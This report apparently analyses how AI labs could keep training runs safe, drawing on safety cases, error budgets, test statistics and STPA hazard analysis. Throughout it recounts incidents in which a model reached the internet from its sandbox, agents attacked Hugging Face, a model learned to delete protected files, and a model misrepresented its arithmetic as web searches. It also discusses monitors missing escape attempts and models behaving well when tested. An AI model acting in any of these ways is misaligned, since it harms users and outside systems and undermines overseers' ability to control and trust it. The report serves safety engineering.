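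A laboratory that wants to continue a training run for another week might argue that the model seldom tries to leave its sandbox, that the sandbox would hold if it did, and that a monitor and an automatic stop would end the run before an escape caused harm. Each claim needs its own evidence, such as the results of tests, attacks on the sandbox and practice stops. On September 20, the sandbox let the model reach the internet and the automatic stop failed. A reviewer who had asked for a record of practice stops might have discovered the problem with the automatic stop beforehand.

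OpenAI's guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Developers should clean up training data, penalize models that exploit their environments, and keep reasoning hidden from automated graders. They should also measure how often a model recognizes that it is being tested, and set a threshold that blocks further progress. OpenAI also recommends measures that resemble site reliability practices, including an on-call person for urgent alerts, an automatic pause for the affected run, and records of the agents' activity that nobody can edit afterward.

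The guidelines would also change who can stop a run. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that several senior managers, such as a research leader, the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review each safety case, and that each manager should have a veto. Under the Preparedness Framework, the safety group makes recommendations that OpenAI's leaders can reject. The managers in charge of training would be accountable for the safety case and the response to incidents, including in their performance reviews, which would give people who want a run to finish a personal reason to keep it safe.

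Laboratories would have to track how a misaligned model's output is used, for example as training data or grades for another model, so that they could remove its effects. This would have made the goblins easier to clean up.

Under one rule, a run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. On September 20, someone acknowledged the alert in three minutes, so this rule alone would have let the run continue. A safer rule would keep the run paused until someone had resolved the alert.

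OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can be as rigorous for AI as for aircraft, because new behavior emerges as models become more capable. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the later use of a model by employees or customers. Still, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026) reports that the company has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use or from internal use to public release. OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access. The Safety Advisory Group "may" review the company's decisions, but OpenAI does not promise that it will.

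By then, three American agencies had asked for similar precautions. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* describes guidance from October 16 that applies standard incident response to AI agents that exceed their instructions. Under the guidance, a laboratory should confirm that its monitors, logs and shutdown mechanisms work before it restarts agents. It should also have a policy for shutting down when a monitor fails, even if nothing suggests that the model has misbehaved. Training should resume only when senior leaders are satisfied with the risk, but the guidance is voluntary and leaves the decision to the company.

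David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports and resigned after the pauses, doubts that rules will be enough. *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, by thezvi, quotes his view that AI companies aren't nearly careful enough and that the problem lies in their culture. A head of safety with a veto may rarely use it in a company where delays are unwelcome.

InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) describes a proposal in which OpenAI says that its pause put it at a competitive disadvantage and that it couldn't know whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. OpenAI wants common standards that require a company to prove its safeguards are adequate whenever a model is about to cross a set capability level. Anthropic has delayed the pretraining of new frontier models by six weeks, a decision it says was unrelated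 to any safety incident.

OpenAI suggests measuring capability by starting with perplexity, combined with other evaluations. Perplexity is another way of expressing the loss, which reliability engineers already monitor for signs of broken hardware. A steady improvement sets off no alarm at ByteDance, but under the proposal it could require a company to show that it can still monitor its model. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity figures from different laboratories are hard to compare and that perplexity doesn't reflect gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI hasn't said who would enforce the limits.

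## Whether an error budget can be set for model behavior

OpenAI ended its widest pause of 2026 once it was confident in its safeguards, without having said beforehand what would make it confident. An error budget removes this discretion because both sides agree on a limit in advance. If a laboratory had such a limit for deception, its staff wouldn't have to argue about it in the week of a launch.

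### Google's case for tolerating failure

Google rejects a reliability target of 100% for nearly everything because users wouldn't notice the difference. Treynor Sloss (2017) points out in *Tenets of SRE* that people reach a service through a laptop, home Wi-Fi, an internet provider and the power grid, which together fail far more often than a very reliable service does. Google has measured the typical error rate of internet providers at between 0.01% and 1%.

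Choosing the target is a product decision. Treynor Sloss would ask what level of availability users will be happy with and what alternatives they have if they aren't. When Google bought YouTube in 2006, it set a lower target for the site than for its business software, because YouTube was still changing quickly and new features mattered more. In Google's example of a service that earns $1 million, raising availability from 99.9% to 99.99% brings in about $900, so the work is worth doing only if it costs less than that.

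Much of this applies to a language model. A chatbot could avoid every factual error only by declining to answer most questions, so a team with a target of zero errors would have to stop releasing models or ignore the target. An error budget lets the team release a model, measure its errors and slow down releases if there are too many.

Treynor Sloss doesn't explain why he makes exceptions for pacemakers and anti-lock brakes, but the reasons are fairly clear. A patient can't simply retry when a pacemaker fails, and one failure can kill. Even in fields like these, engineers don't promise zero failures. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. That target is based on the harm a failure would do, regardless of what passengers would tolerate.

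Google also makes an exception for one kind of failure in its own products. In an application that stores contacts, profile pictures may sometimes fail to load, and engineers should fix this quickly. If the application shows one user's private contacts to another, Google thinks it would be appropriate to take the whole service down while engineers find the fault. Either failure might affect only a single request, but an error budget should cover only the missing pictures.

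### What a budget assumes

For an error budget to work well, engineers have to be able to count the failures and see them soon enough to stop before the budget is gone. The failures also have to be roughly interchangeable, because the budget adds them up. A service with 2.5 million requests a day and an objective of 99.99% may fail 250 requests a day, and each counts the same. Google admits that a failed sign-up matters more than a failed check for new email, but says the total is a reasonable approximation in many cases.

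The harm from any one failure must also have a limit, or a service could cause a disaster while well within its budget. Finally, the damage must be reversible, because exceeding the budget only halts releases, which does not help people already harmed.

| Behavior | Countable | Quickly seen | Interchangeable | Bounded harm | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing a harmless request | Mostly | Yes, users complain | Roughly | Usually | Usually, the user can ask elsewhere |
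| Factual errors | Where a correct answer is known | Often | Within one subject | Depends on the subject | Often |
| Flattery | Only with an imperfect grader | Slowly, since users like it | No | Not for a user in crisis | Sometimes |
| Unauthorized action by an agent | If the records are complete | Not reliably | No | No | Sometimes |
| Help with a mass-casualty weapon | Only if someone recognizes it | Perhaps only after an attack | No | No | No |

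Error budgets are best suited to wrong refusals. A laboratory can send a model a few thousand harmless requests, count the refusals and set a limit. It needs a separate limit for harmful requests that the model wrongly accepts, because under a combined limit a model that rarely refused any request could give dangerous answers and still stay within the budget. *LiSA* (2026), which describes a way for AI safety rules to adapt over time, keeps separate error budgets for the two mistakes.

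An error budget suits factual errors if the laboratory sets a different budget for each use. It would not make sense to count a wrong release date for a film and a wrong dose of a medicine against the same budget, because the wrong dose can injure someone.

Unauthorized actions vary far more in severity. Sending an email without permission and breaking into another company's servers would each count as one unauthorized action. Such actions can also take a long time to find. OpenAI was still discovering old incidents three months after its agents attacked Hugging Face.

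A model's help with a mass-casualty weapon meets none of the conditions. The person who received the help won't report it, and Treynor Sloss's questions about what users will tolerate leave out the victims, who may never have used the service.

Failures in AI systems often take a long time to detect. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) examined 36 publicly documented failures and classified 19 as silent, meaning no alert went off and someone discovered the problem through an audit, a manual review or a complaint. Infrastructure failures took a median of 2 hours to detect. The five failures in which the evaluation itself was at fault took a median of 720 hours (30 days), and with that delay a monthly error budget would expire before anyone knew it was overspent. Bajaj labeled the cases alone, although a second engineer agreed on the type of failure in a sample of 20. Severe incidents are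 also more likely to be publicly documented, so the share of silent failures may differ in ordinary use.

### How many clean tests a low failure rate requires

Suppose a laboratory tests a model n times for a dangerous behavior and never sees it. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. For small p, this is close to e^(−np), which falls to 5% when np is about 3. So after n trials without a failure, the laboratory can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below roughly 3/n.

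Statisticians call this the rule of three, and medical researchers use it for complications that haven't occurred yet. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) credits Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983) with a classic warning that seeing no events doesn't mean there is no risk.

The table applies the rule to a service that handles a billion conversations a day.

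| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Failures a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 1,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 1 |

Even after three million trials without a failure, the service could therefore still fail 1,000 times a day. A company can tolerate 1,000 wrong refusals a day, but not 1,000 useful answers about making a nerve agent. Showing that the service fails at most once a day would take as many trials as it has conversations in three days.

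These figures also assume that the grader catches every failure. If it catches only half, the limit doubles to 6/n. A broken check can also produce a clean record. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026), a study of failures in a working agent system, reports that 67 of the system's checks had been running on empty text for months. Its remedy is to introduce violations deliberately and confirm that the checks detect them.

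A laboratory can run fewer trials if it knows which conversations can produce a failure and tests only those. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 concerns dangerous biology, and the model can give dangerous help only in those conversations. Then 300 trials on that subject without a failure would limit the model's failure rate there to 1%, or one in a million across all conversations. Sampling from all conversations would take 10,000 times as many trials to establish the same limit.

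*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) estimates the chance that a model's next output will contain a new kind of failure, to show how much testing has missed. It builds on a statistical method that can also estimate how likely a biologist is to encounter an undiscovered species. The method divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of observations. If 20 kinds of failure each appeared once in 10,000 test sessions, the chance of a new kind in the next session is about 20/10,000, or 0.2%.

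Developers who check such an estimate repeatedly and stop when it looks good will sometimes stop because of luck. The method in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns* corrects for this, so a developer can check after every session. On records of real coding sessions, it gave tighter limits than a simpler correction did. But the result covers only how likely a new failure is, so a 0.2% chance of a new formatting mistake would look the same as a 0.2% chance of a new way to escape a sandbox.

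### Why failures cluster and tests may not carry over

The rule of three also requires independent trials. Every copy of a model has the same weights, so a prompt that makes one copy misbehave will probably work on the others. A failure that occurs once in a million conversations can become routine for anyone who has the right prompt, and people share such prompts. For the same reason, three million trials that repeat 3,000 prompts a thousand times each may provide little more evidence than 3,000 trials.

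Shared weights also weaken the usual remedy of adding a second check. If two independent reviewers each miss one in 100 of an agent's bad actions, together they miss one in 10,000. If both are copies of the same model and have the same blind spot, they could still miss one in 100. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) cites experiments in which agents based on the same model tended to fail together, and warns engineers not to multiply failure rates without evidence that the failures are independent.

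Clustering also makes it harder to tell whether a system is improving. Pan and colleagues analyzed California road tests from 2017 to 2019, in which Waymo's self-driving cars seemed to leave autonomous mode slightly less often over time. The monthly counts varied about twice as much as independent events would, and after allowing for this, the researchers couldn't distinguish the improvement from chance. A team that tracks an error budget could likewise mistake a month with few failures for an improvement.

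Even a large number of independent tests may not represent real use. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) studies tests that divide a dangerous task into steps and start an agent at each one. In its example, an agent tries each of four steps ten times and always fails. The paper calculates how many attempts at a step the agent could then make in real use with 97.5% confidence that its chance of finishing the whole task stays at or below 1%. The limit is 169 attempts if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but only 10 if the agent keeps its progress after a failure.

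Both figures depend on the assumption that the agent's chance of success at each step is never higher in real use than in the test, whatever has happened before. The test can't check this. In real use, an agent might find better tools or get help from a user. It might also behave well in the test only because it recognizes that it is a test. Differences between simulated and real tools had already made OpenAI's forecast of calculator hacking inaccurate.

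The evidence also goes out of date when the system changes. Pan and colleagues say that after any change to a model, its instructions or its tools, engineers should retest whatever the change could affect. A company that spends weeks on three million trials may have to repeat many of them for its next update.

### Proposals for behavioral objectives

Researchers have proposed several kinds of behavioral objective since late 2025, and the main difference between them is how they treat severe failures.

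Some proposals include model behavior among the ordinary measures of service. *AgentSLA* (2025) proposes a format for service level agreements, which are providers' promises to customers about the quality of a service, and its measures include the share of bias tests an agent passes. *The CASE Framework* (2026) sets an error budget for an agent's decisions. Cost overruns count against the budget, as do policy breaches, actions based on invented facts, and actions beyond the agent's authority. As the budget shrinks, the agent gets less freedom and people review more of its work. This is more flexible than a freeze on releases, but with an objective of 99.9% over 100,000 decisions, the agent could exceed its authority 100 times before its budget ran out.

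Bajaj weights failures by severity, counting a critical failure as 3 points, a high-severity one as 2, a medium one as 1 and a low one as 0.5. The error budget per 1,000 requests depends on the use, from 1 point for decisions such as medical triage to 5 for customer service and 100 for experiments. These weights are too close together for dangerous behavior. A triage service with 100,000 requests a month would have a budget of 100 points, so it could make 33 critical errors without exceeding it.

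Larger weights would help, but someone would have to decide how many wrong refusals equal one death. Pan and colleagues point out that most agent failures are harmless while a few are catastrophic, so an average from a sample without a catastrophe will make the system look safer than it is.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on two sets of tasks. They calculate safety by multiplying how often an agent breaks a rule by the severity of the violations, with low severity counted as 0.25 and high severity as 1. An agent with low-severity violations in 1% of its tasks therefore gets the same score as one with high-severity violations in 0.25%. They leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average could hide rare disasters, and they treat any decline in safety as a violation of a hard constraint.

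*Beyond Code Generation* (2026) also keeps mandatory security rules outside the budget, so they apply however much of the risk allowance remains. It treats an agent's autonomy as a privilege that uses up this allowance, along with money and human attention. The risk depends partly on whether people can undo a failure and how far the damage could spread.

*Agentic Behavior Engineering* (Song, 2026) is the most developed of these proposals. Song sorts every run of an agent into one of five classes: prohibited action, incorrect conclusion, avoidable abstention, appropriate abstention and correct resolution. In an avoidable abstention, the agent refuses or asks for human help although it has the evidence and authority to proceed. Limiting these abstentions prevents an agent from passing its safety tests by referring everything to a person. Song sets the tolerance for prohibited actions, such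 as leaking personal data, at zero.

Song would also judge each situation separately, because a new version might raise overall accuracy from 86% to 91% and still do 4% worse on a rule about personal data, which wouldn't show in an average. Google lets its teams loosen an objective they can't meet, but Song would not let a program that improves the agent change the criteria used to score it.

Song's safety tests require an agent to succeed in all of a set number of repeated trials. This catches frequent failures, but an agent that leaks data 1% of the time would pass ten trials about 90% of the time. The company tolerates no failures, but its test results can't rule out even a fairly high failure rate. Song illustrates the method with constructed examples and reports no controlled experiment.

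### What capability thresholds do differently

AI laboratories use capability thresholds for some of the dangers least suited to an error budget. An error budget is used up as failures occur, but a capability threshold applies once a model can do something dangerous, even if it has never done it. OpenAI could therefore restrict its work on Astra in August 2026 without waiting for the model to attack anyone.

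Under Google's example error budget policy, a release freeze can end simply because old failures drop out of the four-week window. A model doesn't become less capable while a company waits, so OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (version 3.0 as of February 2026) call for stronger safeguards or security instead.

Google says its system works only if the reliability team has real authority to stop launches. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can only make recommendations, even about a model that might be able to break into well-protected computer systems, so its authority is less clear than the authority Google's reliability engineers have over a search engine.

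Capability thresholds also miss some bad behavior, since a model can flatter users or lie about its work without having any dangerous capability. People can disagree about whether a model has reached a threshold, and once it has, someone still needs to measure whether the safeguards work.

### Whether an imperfect target is better than none

Supporters of behavioral budgets can reply that every target is imperfect but having none is worse. Google warns that, without an agreed measure, the balance between caution and speed may depend on who negotiates best. When OpenAI weighed HH's favorable A/B test against its testers' unease, a limit on sycophancy would have given the testers a number to cite too. The launch-blocking rule OpenAI adopted afterward still has no published limit of this kind.

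This reply is convincing for flattery, wrong refusals and everyday errors, which Underwood's quality objective could also cover. The measurements will be rough, and they will become less reliable if a company trains its models on the same measure, but engineers can revise the target as they learn.

For catastrophic behavior, a bad target can be worse than none. Treynor Sloss says a team can spend its error budget on anything it wants, as long as it doesn't overspend. A laboratory that allowed ten unauthorized intrusions a year would have little reason to stop work after the first, even though it might reveal a fault in every copy of the model. Managers could also mistake a year without recorded intrusions for proof of safety.

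A laboratory could instead set error budgets for its safeguards and stop work after any confirmed intrusion. For example, it could stage 1,000 harmless escape attempts each month and require its monitor to catch at least 990. Engineers would know the exact number of attempts and see each miss immediately, and the misses would do no harm. They could set a similar objective for how quickly a run stops after an alert.

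If a model tried to escape in one task out of 10,000 and the monitor missed 1% of attempts, one task in a million would end in an undetected escape. But this calculation assumes the monitor catches real attempts as often as staged ones. People design the staged attempts, and a capable model might find a method none of them had thought of.

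## Google SRE's adoption of hazard analysis and its use on a training run

An error budget can show how often a safeguard fails, but engineers still have to work out which safeguards a system needs. Since 2020, some of Google's reliability engineers have done this with a hazard analysis method that grew out of Nancy Leveson's work at MIT. Safety engineers in aerospace, nuclear power and medicine were already using it. Engineers who use the method name the outcomes they cannot accept, then search a design for ways it could produce them.

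### Reliable parts in an unsafe system

Leveson treats reliability and safety as different properties. A reliable component keeps doing what its designers built it to do. Safety is the absence of losses, and it is a property of the whole system.

In Google's *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein*, Klein, a reliability engineer at the company, explains the difference using a butter knife and an electrical outlet. The knife is hard to break and cuts butter well, and the outlet reliably supplies power. Someone who pushes the knife into the outlet gets a shock, although neither has failed. A stronger knife or a steadier power supply would not prevent the shock.

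Software can be unsafe in the same way. Holthaus's *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google* gives the example of the Ariane 5 rocket, which veered off course and destroyed itself on its first launch. One program passed a number describing the rocket's orientation to another, which handled it as a 16-bit integer. The receiving program had worked well in Ariane 4, but on Ariane 5 the conversion went wrong, and the system treated the result as the rocket's true orientation.

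Behavior hazards often arise without any component failing. In the run that taught a model to delete protected files, the chips, the grader's code and the training all worked as built.

### Accidents as failures of control

Engineers usually explain an outage as a chain of events, such as a bug that combined with weak traffic limits and took down thousands of servers. In *The Evolution of SRE at Google*, Falzone and Treynor Sloss (2024) argue that the starting point of such a chain is arbitrary. It could be the moment the servers went down, the change to the limits, the bug, or the decision to automate maintenance. Engineers who fix one event in the chain may leave in place the conditions for another outage.

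Leveson's accident model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), explains accidents as failures of control. A controller is a person or program that acts on a process to keep it within safe limits. It needs a goal, a way to affect the process, a model of the process's state, and feedback to keep that model correct. If a thermostat's broken thermometer reads 25°C in a freezing room, the thermostat will leave the boiler off, as designed.

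System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is the method for finding such problems in advance. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) is its manual. Analysts first describe the losses, such as a death or the loss of users' trust, without mentioning causes. They then define the hazards, which are states of the whole system that will lead to a loss if outside conditions are bad enough. A system can stay in a hazardous state for weeks before a loss occurs, which gives people time to notice and correct it.

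The next step is to draw the control structure, which shows who controls what and what feedback each controller gets. It can include managers and teams as well as programs. Holthaus says a typical drawing for a Google system has 10 to 15 boxes. Engineers more often draw diagrams of how data flows between programs, but these can have over 100 boxes and don't show which program controls which.

Analysts then examine each action a controller can perform for circumstances that would make it unsafe. These fall into four types, which *STPA for Software Systems* (Klein, Holthaus and Barroso, 2025) illustrates with an engineer who can roll back a faulty release.

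| How an action can be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Not given | The engineer doesn't roll back a service that is returning errors |
| Wrongly given | The engineer rolls back to a version that no longer works with other systems |
| Badly timed | The engineer rolls back too late after the errors begin |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The engineer keeps the rollback in place after the old version starts returning errors |

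Finally, analysts ask what could cause each unsafe action. Suppose a failing service isn't rolled back. The alert may have gone to the wrong group, or it may have reached two teams that share on-call duty and each expected the other to respond. The engineer may have lacked permission to roll back the service and missed the error message. Or the order may have reached the service, but the old version couldn't start because someone had shut down another program it needs. Better alerts would help only in the first case.

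### What error budgets could not do

Treynor Sloss made error budgets central to SRE, so his reasons for wanting something more deserve some attention. He wrote the 2024 article with Tim Falzone, who leads reliability teams for Google Maps' data. They say error budgets worked well when Google's products were mostly web services that stored little, but that today's products can cause privacy breaches, data loss and violations of regulations. These failures have "error budgets of zero", meaning they must never occur, so it isn't enough to keep them rare and repair them quickly.

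Postmortems are also limited because engineers can learn from them only about failures that have happened, and Google works hard to prevent failures. Falzone and Treynor Sloss add that SRE had concentrated on making systems behave as designed, and that they now also want to know whether the design is right.

They illustrate this with an outage in 2021. Google gives its internal services quotas of computing resources, and a program called the quota rightsizer reduces the quota of any service that consistently uses less than its share. The rightsizer received a usage figure for a critical service that was far too low, so it calculated a new quota that gave the service much less than it was using.

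Google had built in a delay of several weeks before such a reduction took effect, so that someone could intervene. But the system did not notify anyone of the pending change. When the delay ended, the reduction took effect and caused a significant outage. Holthaus describes what appears to be the same incident, gives the delay as 30 days, and says indicators showed that the change was coming but no engineer was monitoring them.

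The faults were therefore in two pieces of feedback, the wrong usage figure sent to the program and the missing notice to the engineers. Google had put much more effort into the quota calculation, which worked. A stricter reliability objective for the rightsizer would have had no effect, because the rightsizer reliably did what it was designed to do. The improvements Google's analysts found were in other parts of the system.

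The weeks of delay were useless without someone to look at the pending change. OpenAI likewise had about two months to notice its agents' messages before the attack on Hugging Face.

### Google's results since then

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) cites a pilot study that Google published in 2021. Two engineers working part-time for five months found defects in a system already in use. Google estimated that finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

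Klein's team later analyzed a program for putting road closures on Google Maps before anyone had built it. The program would compare each new list of closures with the previous list and add whatever was new. This design wrongly assumed that the previous list always matched the map. If the program failed to add a closure once, that closure would be on both lists the next time, so the program would never try to add it again. Drivers might then follow the map onto a road closed for a parade.

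The developers had been ready to launch the design. In about 27 hours of combined work, five engineers found seven flaws and corrected them by rewriting the design document. They examined only about a fifth of the control structure. The ordinary review had missed these flaws, which makes them stronger evidence for STPA than a count alone. But nobody tested whether the same engineers would have found them in another 27 hours of review without STPA, and Klein promotes the method inside Google.

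Google also uses a companion method called CAST to study past incidents. *The Case of the Misnamed Cities* (Barroso, 2025) applies it to an incident in which US census data gave Google Maps wrong city names in six states. A conventional investigation attributed the errors to inadequate evaluation tools and poor sampling of states. CAST also showed that the managers who imported the data had relied on a good evaluation result without knowing that the default checks didn't suit this kind of data. None of the checks tested for misnamed cities. Similarly, OpenAI's launch process for ChatGPT included no test for flattery in April 2025.

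STPA has been harder to teach than to demonstrate. About half of the people who registered for Google's first three-day workshop didn't attend, and Holthaus reports that most of those who attended never tried STPA on their own systems. Google responded with short recorded lessons and templates. In March 2026, Klein, Barroso and Holthaus were still teaching the method to engineers from other companies (*STPA for Software Workshop*, 2026). By then, Barroso had used such methods on dozens of Google's internal systems. Google says it is "exploring" Leveson's model, which is more cautious than the 2024 article's claim that the model represents the future of SRE.

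*The intersection of STAMP/STPA and Chaos Engineering* (Nino, 2026), one of Google's newer examples, applies STPA to the behavior of a conversational agent that can make payments through a bank. One unsafe action would be paying without the user's confirmation. In the proposed test, a user tells the agent, "If I save $500 this month, I'll buy that $2,000 laptop", and the agent fails if it buys the laptop. An ordinary availability measure would count that purchase as a successful transaction. Nino describes how to run the test but gives no results.

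### A training run analyzed with STPA

The following analysis is this report's own illustration, and no laboratory has published it. It uses the earlier training run, in which the grader checks a backup copy for the protected files, so deleting everything earns full marks.

One loss to prevent is users losing files they wanted to keep. The corresponding hazard is that training continues while the grader rewards the deletion of protected files. The safety requirement is the reverse of the hazard, so the weights must not update while the grader rewards these deletions.

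The controlled process is the updating of the weights, and its two controllers are the researchers and the recovery software. Researchers write the grader, start and stop the run, and choose which checkpoint to return to. Recovery software replaces broken machines and restarts the run. Researchers get feedback from evaluations of the model's behavior, while the recovery software receives only signals such as machine health and the loss. Drawing this structure shows that the recovery software can restart training without any information about what the model is learning.

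| How the action is unsafe | Unsafe action | Possible safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | Researchers don't stop the run although the model is deleting protected files | Send a count of deleted files to someone with authority to stop the run |
| Wrongly given | Recovery software restarts the run after a machine fails, although the grader has the wrong folder name | Before each restart, check that the grader gives low scores to attempts known to be bad |
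| Badly timed | Researchers order a rollback after the system has erased the last checkpoint from before the mistake | Keep older checkpoints until an evaluation has covered the training since then |
| Stopped too soon | Researchers pause the run but end the pause before anyone has corrected the grader | Keep the run paused until the grader passes the same check |

The automatic restart could be unsafe even if the laboratory evaluates the model. The evaluation results might go into a weekly report that the recovery software can't use. The evaluation might use a wrong folder name copied from the grader and report that no protected files were missing. Or a researcher might see the deletions and stop the run, but the recovery software might treat the stop as a crash and restart it. The model would then still learn to delete files, even though the researcher acted correctly and the software worked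 as designed.

Checking the grader at each restart need not take much time. ByteDance's longest reported job had 175 incidents in three months. If each one led to a restart and the check took a minute, the checks would add about three hours, or 0.14% of the three months. They wouldn't catch a mistake introduced between restarts, so engineers should also run the check whenever someone edits the grader.

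This analysis depends on the list of losses. If the analysts had listed only wasted computing time, restarting with the faulty grader would have counted as safe, and a slow restart would have been the hazard. They would probably have recommended something like ByteRobust. STPA can lead reliability engineers to examine a model's behavior, but only if someone decides that the behavior could cause a loss worth preventing.

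### Published uses on AI systems

Mylius found that leading AI companies' safety frameworks mentioned only unstructured ways to identify hazards, such as workshops and discussions with experts. To test a more systematic approach, Mylius applied STPA to an imaginary company for which other researchers had already sketched a safety case. The company does research on its confidential code using a language model it can't fully trust.

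The analysis found technical, human and organizational causes. For example, the safety team might detect an attempt to take the code but delay the shutdown because the research is urgent, or because the team lacks the authority to overrule the research leaders. A command to clear the model's memory might not work completely, and nobody might check. The model might persuade a human reviewer of its work that something suspicious is fine.

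OpenAI's automatic stop failed in September 2026, a real case of an ineffective command. The company's Safety Advisory Group likewise lacks the authority to overrule its leaders.

These findings are plausible, but they don't show how much STPA would add at a real laboratory. The original sketch wasn't meant to list every cause, so an analyst was likely to find more. Mylius accepts that other systematic methods might have found the same causes. The analysis also covers only a model already in use, and it assumes an earlier study supplied its list of hazards. Mylius recommends that a company try the method on one danger with one or two staff, record the cost, and compare the results with those of its current process.

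Other groups have applied STPA to AI. Carnegie Mellon University's *Using System Theoretic Process Analysis to Advance Safety in LLM-enabled Software Systems* (2024) describes its use on software built on language models. *Quality Control for Real-World STPA* (Thomas and Young, 2026) reports that the US Air Force took one to two weeks to apply it before flight-testing an aircraft flown by AI.

### What the method cannot supply

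Klein and colleagues advertise STPA as a way to find "unknown unknowns", problems nobody knew to look for. The claim is fair when the loss is known and only its causes are unknown. An analyst who lists the loss of users' files doesn't have to foresee that someone will type the wrong folder name. But people still have to name the losses, as Klein agrees in the podcast, and choose what feedback to collect. Before GPT-5.1 began presenting its arithmetic as web searches, an analyst might have listed a loss of trust without thinking to measure this behavior. OpenAI's simulated deployments could help find behaviors that analysts didn't think to measure.

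STPA also doesn't estimate the probability of a loss. Klein says that reliable estimates require many samples, and Mylius argues that expert judgment may be the best available method for severe events without precedent. Both are right about the lack of data, but a laboratory that has found 50 ways for a model to escape its sandbox still needs to test its safeguards to learn whether the remaining risk is one in 100 or one in a million.

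Without probabilities, Google's Maps team decides what to fix by considering how many ways a loss could happen and, above all, how much it would cost to prevent. Klein aims to remove perhaps 80% of the problems for 20% of the cost, and his team usually completes only about a fifth of an analysis because it finds so much by then. Jeffrey Snover, a senior Google engineer, contrasts this with the MIT version used for nuclear plants, which requires people to deal with every problem. Google's shortcut makes sense for road closures, but it is riskier for a model that could help someone make a weapon, because the most expensive problem to fix might also be the one that kills people.

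The method also takes skill. Thomas and Young audited a government project that had spent years applying STPA to an important information system, with disappointing results. They scored it against an industry standard with 70 items, and 57 received zero, meaning the team hadn't addressed them at all. The engineers were talented but had no formal training in STPA, no experienced guide, and no plan for checking the work. The standard appeared only in March 2025, so the team may not have had it for much of the project.

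Thomas helped develop STPA, so he has an interest in blaming the team's use of the method rather than the method itself. His audit supports that explanation, but a laboratory would have to provide the training and guidance the team lacked. Google's experience suggests that a workshop alone won't be enough.

Laboratories may try to save that effort by having a language model do the analysis. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) reports that language models can complete parts of an STPA with high accuracy, based on tests against analyses that engineers and researchers had built. Matching those analyses doesn't show that a model would find a hazard its users had overlooked. A laboratory that asked its newest model to analyze that model's own training would also be relying on the model to point out its own faults.
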